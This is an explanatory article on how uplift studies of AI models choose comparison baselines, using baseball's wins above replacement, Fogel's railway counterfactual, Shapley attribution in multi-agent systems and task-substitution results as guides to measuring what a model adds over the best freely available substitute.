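# Replacement-level baselines for measuring what an AI model adds to human performance

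## What is a replacement-level baseline, and why would an uplift study use one?

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give one group the model and another group something else, the baseline, then set both groups the same work and compare their scores. A replacement-level baseline is the best substitute that the participants could freely get if the model did not exist. The study therefore measures only what the model adds beyond that substitute. The name comes from baseball, where analysts value a player by comparing him with the sort of player a club could quickly sign for very little money.

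The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured effect. Suppose novices with a new model finish 60% of a programming exercise, while similar novices finish 30% with web search alone and 54% with an older, free model. The new model's effect is 30 percentage points compared with web search, but 6 compared with the older model. Someone could use the same result to claim truthfully that the model doubles what novices can do, or that it hardly matters.

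This problem also arises in real trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One brought up the trials of Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code to programmers. Programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, so any effect of Copilot is relative to some earlier tool, and a reader who does not know which tool will struggle to interpret the number.

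### Arms, counterfactuals and baselines

Most uplift studies are randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign each participant to one of two or more groups, called arms. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 had this design, with one arm given access to a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and another serving as a control. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

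Each participant has two possible scores, one with the model and one without it, and the difference between them is the model's effect on her. She does the task in only one condition, so the other score, called the counterfactual, is never observed. Statisticians call this way of setting out the problem the potential outcomes framework. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average counterfactual score for a group, though not the score for any one person. Because chance alone decides who lands in which arm, the arms are similar on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so the comparison arm's average can stand in for what the model arm would have scored without the model.

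An uplift study has to define what people can use when they work without the model. The comparison is fairly clear in a drug trial, because patients who don't get the drug from the researchers will probably not get it at all. But someone without an AI model still has a browser, colleagues, older software and perhaps another chatbot. Paskov and colleagues found that studies handle this very differently. Some restrict the comparison arm to basic internet search or non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or alternative software. They treat the choice as a matter of construct validity, meaning whether a study measures what it is intended to measure. Randomisation doesn't solve this problem, because a trial can assign people correctly and still compare the model with the wrong alternative.

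*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists contradictory uses of the word "uplift" among leading organisations. The research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harm. When OpenAI uses the word, it means a change in model performance between model versions. Here, uplift means the change in people's task performance caused by access to an AI model, relative to a stated comparison. The change can be negative, and Paskov and colleagues call the label a misnomer because not every uplift study finds an improvement.

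They also distinguish two terms that researchers often use interchangeably. A *control condition* is the comparison group that researchers need to identify the causal effect in a single study. A *baseline* is a reference point for judging how big an effect is, across studies or over time. A trial with a web-search arm has a good control condition. But if a regulator wants to know what the model adds to the free tools everybody already has, web search is a poor baseline, however carefully the trial is run.

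A research team can build a replacement-level baseline into its trial by giving the comparison arm the free substitute, which makes the control and the baseline the same. Alternatively, the team can give the comparison arm web search and take an estimate of the substitute's performance from elsewhere. It then has to assume that the two sets of participants, tasks and scoring rules are comparable, which is a large assumption when a typical study has about a hundred participants.

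An uplift study would use a replacement-level baseline mainly because of the decision it is meant to inform. When a developer withholds a model, the people who would have used it turn to the next best option, so the effect of the decision depends on how much more the model would have helped them than that option does. Several people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended something similar as general practice. They wanted researchers to describe the earlier technology or workflow that the AI displaces and to match the reference point to the decision at hand. Other questions call for other baselines. Measuring how far language models as a whole have changed what a novice can do requires a comparison with no model, where the comparison arm usually has only web search. A replacement-level comparison would miss most of that change.

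### Replacement level in baseball

Baseball analysts have argued over the same choice of zero point for decades, with far more data. Baseball-Reference's *WAR Comparison Chart* dates value over replacement player, or VORP, to 1995, when Keith Woolner developed it on a mailing list for Boston Red Sox fans. He argued in Sports Illustrated's *whats his vorp* (2004) that a type of player any team can get cheaply gives no team an advantage, so analysts should measure how much better a player is than freely available talent. Wins above replacement, or WAR, is the better-known statistic built on this idea. It counts the runs a player adds beyond what a replacement would and converts them into wins, at about ten runs per win.

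The analysts rejected two more obvious places to put the zero. One is the average player. Baseball-Reference's *WAR Explained* points out that average players are fairly rare and can be expensive. When a star gets injured, his stand-in is usually much worse than average. An average baseline also gives an average player no credit for playing more. A pitcher who throws 200 average innings and one who throws 50 both score zero, although any club would pay much more for the 200.

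The other candidate for the baseline is an empty position. But clubs always field a shortstop, and a statistic that compared him with an empty position would credit him with every routine ball that a minor leaguer would also have fielded. In The Hardball Times' *The “R” in WAR*, Kyle Sammin writes that a replacement-level player is "not one who gives your team nothing", since such a player would not be on a major-league roster. A team of replacements would still win some games.

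How many games a team of replacements would win is a matter of convention, within limits. FanGraphs' *Unifying Replacement Level* quotes the analyst Tom Tango's definition of replacement level as the talent that a club can hire at the minimum salary on the open market, or get in a trade by giving up very little. In March 2013 FanGraphs and Baseball-Reference, the two sites that publish the main versions of WAR, agreed to set the winning percentage of a team with this talent at .294, or 47.7 wins in a 162-game season. The 30 clubs play 2,430 games a year, each with one winner. Thirty clubs of replacements, at 47.7 wins each against normal opposition, would account for about 1,430 of those wins. The remaining 1,000 are the wins above replacement divided among the league's players.

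FanGraphs had some evidence that a level in this region was about right. Its managing editor, Dave Cameron, had looked at 24 position players acquired that winter on minor-league contracts or waiver claims, a group about as close to freely available talent as anyone can observe. Over the previous two seasons and more than 10,000 plate appearances, they had produced almost exactly zero WAR, measured against the site's older, slightly lower replacement level.

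Before the agreement, FanGraphs set replacement level at .265 and Baseball-Reference set it at .320. An ESPN writer noticed that Jack Morris, a pitcher with a very long career, had 56.9 WAR on one site and 39.3 on the other, a large enough difference to decide whether he was a plausible Hall of Famer. The writer took this as a sign that the statistic was unreliable. The sites also measured pitching differently, but Cameron found that the two methods gave nearly identical results for Morris, rating him slightly above average. He attributed the 17.6-win gap to the sites' different assumptions about how well a replacement would have pitched.

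WAR is also meant to separate a player's contribution from his circumstances. Clubs accept weaker hitting from players who can field the difficult positions, so an average hitter is worth more at shortstop than at first base. Baseball-Reference's *Position Player WAR Calculations and Details* lists fixed adjustments per 1,350 innings, roughly a full season: catchers gain 9 runs and shortstops gain 7, while first basemen lose 9.5 and designated hitters, who bat but do not field, lose 15. Runs also come more easily in some ballparks than in others. For pitchers, Baseball-Reference's *Wins Above Replacement* describes corrections for the ballpark, the opponents faced and the quality of the fielders behind them.

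Even with baseball's detailed records, the level of free talent at a given position remains an estimate. Baseball Prospectus compared three ways of calculating it. At first base the results were close, putting the replacement 8.7 to 10.6 runs below average over 162 games. For the designated hitter they were half a run, 20.2 runs and zero.

### Fogel's railways

Robert Fogel used the same reasoning in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), where he asked what the United States would have lost in 1890 if it had had no railways. He argued that a railway only slightly cheaper than the existing transport, and otherwise a perfect substitute for it, would have spread everywhere while adding very little value. The railway's wide use therefore didn't establish its importance, though earlier historians had tended to think it made that importance obvious. Similarly, heavy use of an AI model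 is no evidence that it does much more than the free alternative.

Fogel measured the "social saving", which is the extra cost of shipping the same goods between the same places by the next best means. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, explains how strongly the result depends on that alternative. If Americans had had only wagons, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. With canals as the alternative, the saving on farm goods travelling between regions came to about 1%. The two figures cover different traffic, so they should not be divided, but the gap is large enough to show that the choice of alternative matters. Fogel extended the calculation to all freight and put the total at no more than 4.7% of gross national product.

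Fogel also allowed for canals that Americans might have built if there had been no railways. He studied the terrain as a canal engineer would and argued that 37 more canals, totaling about 5,000 miles, would have paid for themselves. Railways were worth most where the alternative was a wagon rather than a canal. Fogel's contemporary Albert Fishlow, whose estimates Leunig also reviews, attributed only 8% of the saving to the trunk lines, because the busiest routes tended to run where good canals already existed.

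The main modern criticism is that such a calculation counts only transport costs and holds the rest of the economy fixed. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) estimate how manufacturing changed as railways improved counties' access to markets. Many counties were producing less than was efficient, for reasons such as scarce credit or high markups, so when cheaper transport led them to expand, the value of their output rose by more than its cost. With the 1890 population held fixed, they find that losing the railways would have lowered national productivity by a further 5.5%, on top of the 2.7% they take as Fogel's figure, roughly tripling the total loss. If the population is also allowed to shrink because fewer immigrants arrive, the loss reaches 27%. They also find that Fogel's extra canals would have offset only a small part of the loss.

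A similar objection applies to uplift trials. Just as Fogel kept the goods and destinations the same with and without railways, a trial keeps the task the same with and without the model. Outside the trial, a person with a better model may take on work she would never have attempted with the free one. A comparison on a fixed task won't measure that gain, even if the substitute is well chosen.

### From players to models

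In an uplift study, the model being tested corresponds to the player, and the best freely available substitute corresponds to the replacement. The choice of substitute, whether a free chatbot or something else, has to be justified separately. Results also depend on the tooling through which people use the model (the interface, search, code execution and agent software) and on the operator's knowledge of the subject and practice with AI. These correspond to the park, the position and the fielders. A strong score from experts with excellent software may owe as much to the experts and the software as to the model, just as a pitcher may look better than he is if he works in a big park with good fielders behind him.

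No published uplift study appears to use baseball's term "replacement level"; researchers describe the idea as "counterfactual", "marginal" or "net new" instead. The field also has no equivalent of baseball's 2013 agreement on .294. The closest is a proposal from people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues for standard bundles of baselines and controls in common settings, such as academic research or professional services.

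The sports analogy is imperfect because a replacement player takes the injured player's spot, whereas people add a language model to the tools they already have, as Paskov and colleagues note. Someone with the new model can still search the web or ask a free chatbot for a second opinion, so a fair trial has to allow both in the model arm as well as the baseline arm. Otherwise, it compares the new model alone with the substitute alone, and few real users are in that situation.

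The more serious difficulty is that the contributions of a person and a model may not add up, as those of baseball players nearly do. According to Baseball-Reference, adding the WAR of everyone on a roster to the 48 wins of a replacement team gives a total very close to the number of games the team actually won. A shortstop's value therefore stays roughly the same when he changes clubs. But suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator scores 20 alone and a model scores 50 alone. Together they might score 50 if she copies its output, 80 if she catches its mistakes, or 40 if she overrules it when it is right.

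One researcher in the interviews, who worked at an AI company, expected a complete beginner with AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use the tools. This expectation, which is not a trial result, describes what statisticians call an interaction, where the size of one factor's effect depends on the level of another. Skill also affects how much an operator gets from the free substitute, so it is hard to guess whether more skill raises or lowers the new model's uplift. A skilled operator may get so much from a free model that the new one adds little, or she may be the only person able to use what is new about it. So a model has no single value above replacement like Morris's 39.3 wins, and any figure for it applies only to particular operators working with particular tools.

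## How is a model's value above replacement calculated?

A model's value above replacement is the difference between the average score of people working with the new model and that of comparable people working with the best free substitute, called the replacement. Both scores also depend on the tools and the people, so let Y(a, t, s) be the average score on a given task for people with assistant a, tooling t and skill s, where skill covers both the subject and the use of AI. The assistant is the new model (m), the replacement (r) or no language model (0).

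The two quantities are then:

- uplift over no model = Y(m, t, s) − Y(0, t, s)
- value above replacement = Y(m, t, s) − Y(r, t, s)

Only the assistant changes within each line. Adding and subtracting Y(r, t, s) in the first line splits it into two parts:

Y(m, t, s) − Y(0, t, s) = [Y(r, t, s) − Y(0, t, s)] + [Y(m, t, s) − Y(r, t, s)]

In words, the new model's uplift over no model equals the replacement's uplift over no model plus the new model's value above replacement.

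In a hypothetical trial with three arms, people with only web search succeed at the task 30% of the time, people with a free model 50%, and people with the new model 60%. The new model's uplift over no model is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The free model would have provided 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 of that, so the new model's value above replacement is 0.10. Without the free-model arm, researchers could measure the 0.30 uplift but not how much of it the free model would have provided.

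The identity is arithmetic, so it holds whether the models help or do harm. Combining results from separate trials can still be misleading, because the two Y(r, t, s) terms cancel only if they are the same quantity. If one team measures the free model's uplift among biology students and another measures the new model's advantage among professional programmers, the sum is not the new model's uplift for either group. The same problem arises if the trial design gives the new model better agent software than the free one, because the measured difference then includes some of the software's effect.

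Value above replacement can be negative, for instance if the new model refuses requests that the free one answers. The replacement's own uplift should not be negative if people choose well, since anyone who does worse with a free chatbot can go back to web search. In that case, value above replacement is at most equal to uplift over no model, so a trial whose comparison arm has no language model gives an upper bound. But people may keep using a free model that misleads them. If they succeeded only 25% of the time with it, the new model's advantage over it would be 0.35, more than its uplift over search alone.

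The smaller quantity is also much harder to measure. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Using the invented success rates above and the standard formula for comparing two proportions, they need about 40 people per arm to tell 60% from 30%, but about 385 per arm to tell 60% from 50%. At the stricter 0.5% level that Kelly and colleagues propose for novel causal claims, the second figure rises to about 650. A typical trial, with about 100 participants in total, could easily miss a value above replacement of ten percentage points.

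The notation also helps clarify definitions written in words. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied planning tasks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They define material uplift as the increase in capability over what someone can achieve with other publicly available research or tools. Read literally, those tools could include a free chatbot, but the comparison group had the internet through a traditional search engine, so the study estimated Y(m, t, s) − Y(0, t, s).

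They also distinguish generative uplift, where people write a plan with the model from the start, from revisionist uplift, where people use the model to improve an existing plan. They estimate generative uplift by comparing separate groups, which fits the notation directly. For revisionist uplift, they compare one group's plans after a first day without the model with the same group's plans after a second day with it. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so the difference includes whatever people would have gained from another day's work and does not isolate Y(m, t, s) − Y(0, t, s) for the revising task.

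### Differences and ratios

Many people would describe the example with ratios instead of differences. The success rate of people with the new model is twice the rate of people with search only and 1.2 times the rate of people with the free model.

| Comparison | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Free model against search only | 0.20 | 1.67 |
| New model against free model | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| New model against search only | 0.30 | 2.00 |

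The first two differences add up to the third, but the first two ratios must be multiplied to get the third ratio: 0.50/0.30 × 0.60/0.50 = 0.60/0.30. The free model improves on search by 67% and the new model improves on the free one by 20%, but the total improvement is 100%, not the 87% you would get by adding them.

Even the new model's share of the total gain depends on the scale. When gains are measured as differences, its value above replacement is a third of its uplift over no model. The share is about 26% on a log scale, where ratios become quantities that can be added. Both figures are correct, so a claim such as "the new model accounts for a third of the gain" needs to state the scale.

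A ratio also doesn't show the starting level. A rise from 50% to 60% gives a ratio of 1.2, but so does a rise from 5% to 6% or from 75% to 90%. The ratio also changes if we count failures instead of successes. When success rises from 50% to 60%, failures fall from 50% to 40%, a ratio of 0.8. Some analysts report odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. By that measure, the new model's advantage is 3.5 over search alone and 1.5 over the free model. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, a review of medical trials, warns that odds ratios tend to be higher than ratios of plain risks, sometimes substantially.

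An appendix table in Gupta and colleagues summarises earlier uplift studies by ratios such as 1.70, 2.53 and 4.16, which are hard to interpret without the comparison arm's scores. If 4.16 were a ratio of success rates, the comparison arm could have scored at most 24%, because no success rate exceeds 100%, but it could have scored almost anything below that. The ratio would fit a rise from 1% to about 4% or from 20% to 83%. Ratios of expert ratings are even harder to interpret, because they also depend on how the scale is numbered. On a scale from 0 to 10, scores of 5 and 6 have a ratio of 1.2. If the researchers number the same scale from 1 to 11, the scores become 6 and 7 and the ratio falls to 1.17, although the difference is still one point.

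Differences have drawbacks too. A ten-point gain means something different when the comparison arm scores 2% than when it scores 50%, and a comparison arm that scores 95% leaves room for a gain of only five points. Medical researchers have long debated this, and their guidance is to report both the difference and the ratio. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT 2010 reporting standard for trials, explains that relative measures are generally more stable across groups with different starting risks but can exaggerate an effect when the outcome is rare. Its worked example first gives the number of patients who died within 90 days, which was 2,459 of 13,415 on one drug and 2,333 of 13,356 on another. It then gives the ratio, 1.05, and the difference, just under one percentage point, each with a confidence interval.

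Few medical trials follow the advice. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found that only 8% of the trials reviewed reported both effects with their intervals. It suggests that reporting the event rate in each arm plus one effect estimate of either kind may be enough. For an uplift study, this would mean publishing Y for every arm, with the number of participants and the scoring scale. Readers can calculate every figure in this section from 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, but none of them from "2.0" alone.

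### Removing a contributor or replacing it

Uplift over no model is calculated by removing the model and keeping everything else the same, and value above replacement by also putting a substitute in the model's place. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general treatment of this distinction for systems in which several AI agents work together. These systems have no human users, so the paper supports the formalism but provides no figure for human uplift.

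Lu and colleagues give each agent a reference state, which takes the agent's place when the researchers intervene on it. The reference state can be empty, which removes the agent, or it can be an agent with the same role, instructions and tools but a different underlying model. Let v(S) be the system's average score after the researchers replace every agent in the set S with its reference state and leave the others alone. If S contains no agents, v(S) is the original system's average score.

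The simplest measure, called leave-one-out, changes only agent i:

leave-one-out score of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

The score is the result after the change minus the result before it, so a harmful swap has a negative score. If replacing an agent's model lowers the success rate by 0.05, the score is −0.05 and the original model's value above replacement in that role is 0.05. Value above replacement in a human trial has the same structure, where the assistant changes while the tooling and operators stay the same.

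Leave-one-out can fail when contributors overlap. Suppose two agents do the same job, either can get the system to a 60% success rate alone, and without both the system always fails. Removing one costs nothing, so leave-one-out gives each a score of zero, although removing both loses everything. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with this by averaging over contexts. Imagine changing the agents one after another, in every possible order, and recording the change in score when agent i's turn comes. The Shapley value is the average of those changes:

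φ(i) = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of agents and S runs over all sets of agents that leave out i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the agents in S come before i. In the example with two agents, each goes first in half the orders, with no loss, and second in the other half, with a loss of 0.60. Each therefore has a removal score of −0.30, and the two scores sum to the full loss.

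Something like this happened in one of the paper's benchmarks, a set of office tasks called WorkBench, where two of the five workers had the same role. In two arrangements without a central coordinator, leave-one-out gave most agents almost no importance, and its ranking had correlations of only 0.10 and 0.50 with the Shapley ranking. But leave-one-out needs only one run for each agent plus one for the full system, while the number of runs for Shapley values roughly doubles with every agent added. In a human trial, each run would be another arm with its own participants.

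In the main experiments, every agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For the replacement condition, the researchers swapped one agent's model for GPT-OSS-120B, which they describe as the same provider's strongest open-weight (publicly downloadable) model. They then measured how evenly the scores were spread across agents using normalised entropy, which is 1 when all agents have scores of equal size and 0 when a single agent has the whole effect. The figures below are for PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, and use Shapley values.

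| Arrangement of the agents | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: no communication | 0.724 | 0.711 |
| Decentralised: agents share findings with one another | 0.713 | 0.469 |
| Centralised: an orchestrator assigns and combines the work | 0.580 | 0.929 |
| Hybrid: an orchestrator, and workers also share findings | 0.599 | 0.817 |

When a system has an orchestrator, removing agents concentrates the credit on the orchestrator, while replacing their models spreads it across the agents. The other three benchmarks show the same pattern in both arrangements that include an orchestrator. Removing the orchestrator lowered the success rate by 0.16 to 0.34, because the workers depended on it for their assignments. Giving the orchestrator the free model instead changed the success rate by between −0.04 and +0.03, so GPT-5.4 was barely better than the substitute in this role, even though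 the role itself was indispensable.

However, the pattern reverses in the decentralised arrangement on PlanCraft. It also reverses in the centralised arrangement on PlanCraft and on WorkBench when Lu and colleagues use leave-one-out instead of Shapley values. Entropy depends only on the relative sizes of the scores, so five effects that are all close to zero can look evenly spread when they are mostly noise. Comparing the scores directly gives better evidence. Across all agents and benchmarks, the median size of a replacement effect was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for removal, and 46% of the replacement effects were positive.

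Some roles did depend on the model. In the programming benchmark, only the Coder agent could write the solution. The system failed without it, and swapping its model for GPT-OSS-120B lowered the success rate in all four arrangements. So a component can matter both when it is removed and when its model is replaced, but only the replacement test gives any information about whether a better model is worth having there.

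The result also depends on the substitute. In a separate experiment on PlanCraft, Lu and colleagues started with agents running on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and tried five smaller open models in their place. The weakest, Llama-3.2-3B, produced almost no useful actions, and replacing an agent with it had much the same effect as removing the agent. Replacing one agent with any of the other four changed average success by a few points. With three agents replaced, systems using Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to the original, while those using the Qwen3 models fell 5 to 6 points below it, even though two of the three Qwen3 models were larger than the Llama model.

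In the notation for human trials, Y(r, t, s) likewise approaches Y(0, t, s) as the replacement gets worse, so value above replacement approaches uplift over no model. A developer who wanted a new model to look valuable could therefore pick a weak replacement and still call the result value above replacement. Readers can easily spot this if the report names the exact replacement and gives its raw score.

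A model's value above replacement can also depend on which outcome is measured. In a medical system where the agents play doctors and reviewers, Lu and colleagues replaced one agent's model at a time with an open model, Qwen 3.5. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score for ethical reasoning by 0.06, so the original model's value above replacement was positive for accuracy and negative for ethical reasoning.

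Estimating how a system would score without a component takes much less work than running it that way. Lu and colleagues tested this shortcut by having a language model predict how a system would have done without a given agent. On individual PlanCraft tasks, the predictions disagreed with the actual runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted successes where the reduced system failed. Stronger models were no more reliable. The study tested only AI predictions about AI systems, but it is a reason to be careful with any uplift figure that uses someone's guess in place of a comparison arm.

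### When people change what they work on

A fixed task, like Fogel's fixed freight, leaves out the new work that people take on when they get a better tool. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, compares three ways of calculating the resulting gain in productivity. Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the work people did before they had AI takes without AI than with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work they choose once they have AI. Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their output becomes once they have rearranged their time. Under some assumptions,

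uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed software changes), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still writes four documents but now finishes eight pull requests. Her old work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new work takes eight hours with AI instead of twelve, an uplift of 50%. If the value of her day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, or 41%.

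The value lies in between because she chose each day's mix of tasks over an alternative. With AI, she could have kept her old mix and done a third more of everything in her eight hours. She chose a different mix, so the new day must be worth at least a third more than the old one, which is the lower limit. Without AI, she could have completed two-thirds of her new workload in eight hours. She preferred her old mix, so the old day must have been worth at least two-thirds of the new one. The new day is therefore worth at most one and a half times the old one.

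Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the general result under three conditions: people divide their time in the best way for their own objective, AI doesn't slow any task down, and doubling every task doubles the value. Economists have long used the same inequality to measure the cost of living, where a fixed basket of goods misses the savings people make by switching to whatever has become cheaper. METR also notes that the inequality can fail in practice because people allocate their time according to how much they think AI helps, and because they may spend time on a tool now to learn it for later.

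When the speed-up is large, the three measures differ more widely. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, they become 67%, 124% and 200%. The extreme case is what METR calls a Cadillac task, one that people take on only because AI has made it so quick. *Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors began building personal apps once a coding model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Writing them by hand would have taken months longer, but he had hardly built any before, which suggests that he did not value them much. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), an earlier draft, compares this to a machine that turns lead into gold. Someone who then buys a lot of cheap gold could claim, by valuing it at the old price, to have become vastly richer.

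The source of the tasks in a fixed-task trial therefore matters. For value above replacement, the "before" condition is the free model, so the old tasks are those that people already do with it. If the researchers take their tasks from that work, and the conditions hold, the measured speed-up is a lower limit on the gain in value. If they take them from the logs of people who already use the new model, the speed-up is an upper limit, possibly a very loose one. These limits apply to ratios of time over a whole workload and do not transfer directly to a difference in success rates on one exercise, such as the 0.10 in the earlier example.

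Estimating the gain in total output from a speed-up on one task also requires knowing how readily people switch between tasks. Cunningham calculates that making a tenth of someone's working time five times as productive raises total output by 8.7% if the tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, and by 400% if they substitute for each other perfectly. Neither extreme is realistic, but a task-level trial cannot show where between them the actual gain falls.

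Letting participants choose their own tasks can bias the results. From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers submitted their own tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would probably have helped most, and METR thinks its estimates of the speed-up are likely too low. It lists a return to fixed tasks among its options.

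Researchers can ask workers about value directly. METR (2026) asked technical workers separately how AI had changed the speed and the value of their work, because extra tasks of little importance can inflate the speed figure. Among 349 respondents, the median self-reported change in value was 1.4 to 2 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. Respondents also had to estimate the value of the work they would have done without AI, a situation they never experienced.

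The inequality matters less for trials of dangerous tasks. These trials measure how likely someone is to succeed at one particular task, rather than the value of a whole working day, so a fixed task is the right choice even if almost nobody attempts it with today's free tools. But a better model might also lead more people to try. Because the trial assigns everyone the task, value above replacement measures the change in success per attempt and leaves out any change in how many people make one.

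## What counts as the freely available substitute?

A substitute counts as freely available here if the operator can get it without special permission and at a price that hardly matters to her. It can still cost money. A baseball club pays its replacement players the minimum salary, and a company that already buys chatbot subscriptions can switch to a rival's model for about the same price. Whether a substitute is freely available therefore depends on who needs it. Twenty dollars a month may hardly matter to the company but rule out the same chatbot for a student.

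There are at least seven candidates, and each answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Whose replacement it could be |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | What can people do from memory and reasoning? | Almost nobody's, outside an exam room |
| Web search without AI | How far have language models as a whole changed what people can do? | Very few people's today |
| Web search with AI answers | What does a dedicated model add to an ordinary search? | People who have never taken up a chatbot |
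| Free commercial chatbot | What does the new model add for ordinary users? | Most individuals, if the chatbot will do the task |
| Best open-weight model | What does the new model add to something nobody can withdraw? | People with the hardware or a hosting account, especially if they need privacy |
| Paid earlier model | What does this release add to the last one? | Subscribers and companies |
| Human expert | Can the model stand in for hired help? | Organisations with money and time |

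The right choice also depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to withhold one model can treat its rivals' chatbots as substitutes, because they will still be available. A government considering a rule for every commercial model can't, because the rule would affect those chatbots too. Open-weight models would still be available. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that developers can never withdraw a model once they publish its weights, because anyone can keep and share a copy. The best open-weight model is therefore the natural comparison for such a rule, at least for people who can use it.

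Researchers can use human experts in a study in two ways. They can let participants in the comparison arm consult an expert, which tests the model against hired help, or they can have experts do the task themselves, which gives a reference score but no evidence of what a novice could do without the model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They note that developers sometimes claim a model beats the human average without defining how expert those humans were. They ask developers to describe the people behind any human baseline and how the scores were obtained. They ask developers without a human baseline to explain why and justify some other comparison.

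### When web search includes AI

Google began placing AI-written summaries above many of its search results in 2024, so participants can now use a language model without opening a chatbot. A comparison arm with ordinary web search therefore no longer gives a clean estimate of Y(0, t, s), the score with no language model. In the earlier example, people succeeded 30% of the time with search alone and 60% with the new model. If AI answers raised the success rate in the search arm to 40%, the measured uplift would fall from 30 points to 20, even though the new model had not changed.

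McCaslin and colleagues quote a definition of uplift studies that has the same problem. Under this definition, the studies measure a model's effect "relative to status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". Internet search was a fair description of the status quo when few people had a chatbot. Now "status quo tools" and "internet search" can mean different comparison arms, because the status quo for many people includes a chatbot, and internet search itself often includes AI.

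It is hard to recreate an internet without AI. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested restricted laptops or blocking sites at the network level, which can keep participants away from a chatbot's own website. But a search engine may serve an AI answer from the same address as its ordinary results, so the researchers also have to suppress the answer on the page. Even then, some of the pages that people find will be the work of language models. An archive from before 2022 would avoid most of this, at the cost of removing every later human-written page as well, some of which may be useful for the task. (Participants who break the rules are a separate problem.)

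A team that wants to measure uplift over no model has to accept some version of an internet without AI. If it wants to measure value above replacement, it can leave AI answers switched on in every arm, since people outside the trial have them too. Either way, readers need to know which search engine participants used, when they used it, and whether AI answers appeared, because "web search" alone could describe two quite different baselines.

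### A rule for choosing the replacement

The replacement is the option that this operator would choose, given her money, hardware and time, what she knows to exist, and the safeguards on each option. For operator i, it can be written as

r(i) = the option a in F(i) with the largest V × p(a) − c(a)

F(i) is the set of options that person i knows about, can afford and can run. V is what success is worth to her, p(a) is her estimate of her chance of success with option a, and c(a) is the money and time option a takes. If she knows a chatbot will refuse the task, p(a) for that chatbot is no higher than her chance without it.

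A user chooses a substitute based on what she believes about the options, but the baseline score, Y(r, t, s), measures how well she actually does with it. If she overrates a familiar chatbot, she will keep using it even when a better free model exists. Her baseline score is then lower, so the model being evaluated has a larger value above replacement for her.

A simpler rule would be to take the best substitute in existence, which requires no information about the operator. But a developer who wanted a new model to look harmless could then name an open model that hardly anyone in the relevant population could use. The rule is more reasonable for highly motivated people, because they will search harder and should choose something closer to the best they could have found.

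Researchers can find out what people would choose by asking them before the trial, or by giving the comparison arm a realistic budget and letting participants pick anything except the new model. The second approach doesn't rely on people predicting their own behaviour, but it produces an average over several substitutes, which is hard to interpret or reproduce unless the researchers record what each participant used.

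A hobbyist and a well-funded software team might both want to port an old program to a new programming language within two weeks. The success rates below are invented.

| Option | Hobbyist | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Web search with AI answers | 15% | 35% |
| Free chatbot | 30% | 50% |
| Paid earlier model | 45%, but over her budget | 65% |
| Best open model, on rented servers | 45%, but she doesn't know she could use it | 70% |
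| Outside expert | Far over her budget | 85%, but busy until next month |
| New model | 55% | 80% |

The hobbyist's replacement is the free chatbot, so the new model's value above replacement is 25 percentage points for her. The team would use the open model, so for them it is 10 points. A trial that gave both groups the free chatbot would measure gains of 25 points for the hobbyist and 30 for the team, wrongly suggesting that the team had more to gain. If the trial gave both groups the open model, each would appear to gain 10 points, which is right for the team but 15 points too low for the hobbyist.

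A single figure for a whole population should be an average in which each group is compared with its own replacement. With nine hobbyists for every team, the average is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 points per attempt. That average may be the wrong number for a decision that mostly concerns the teams.

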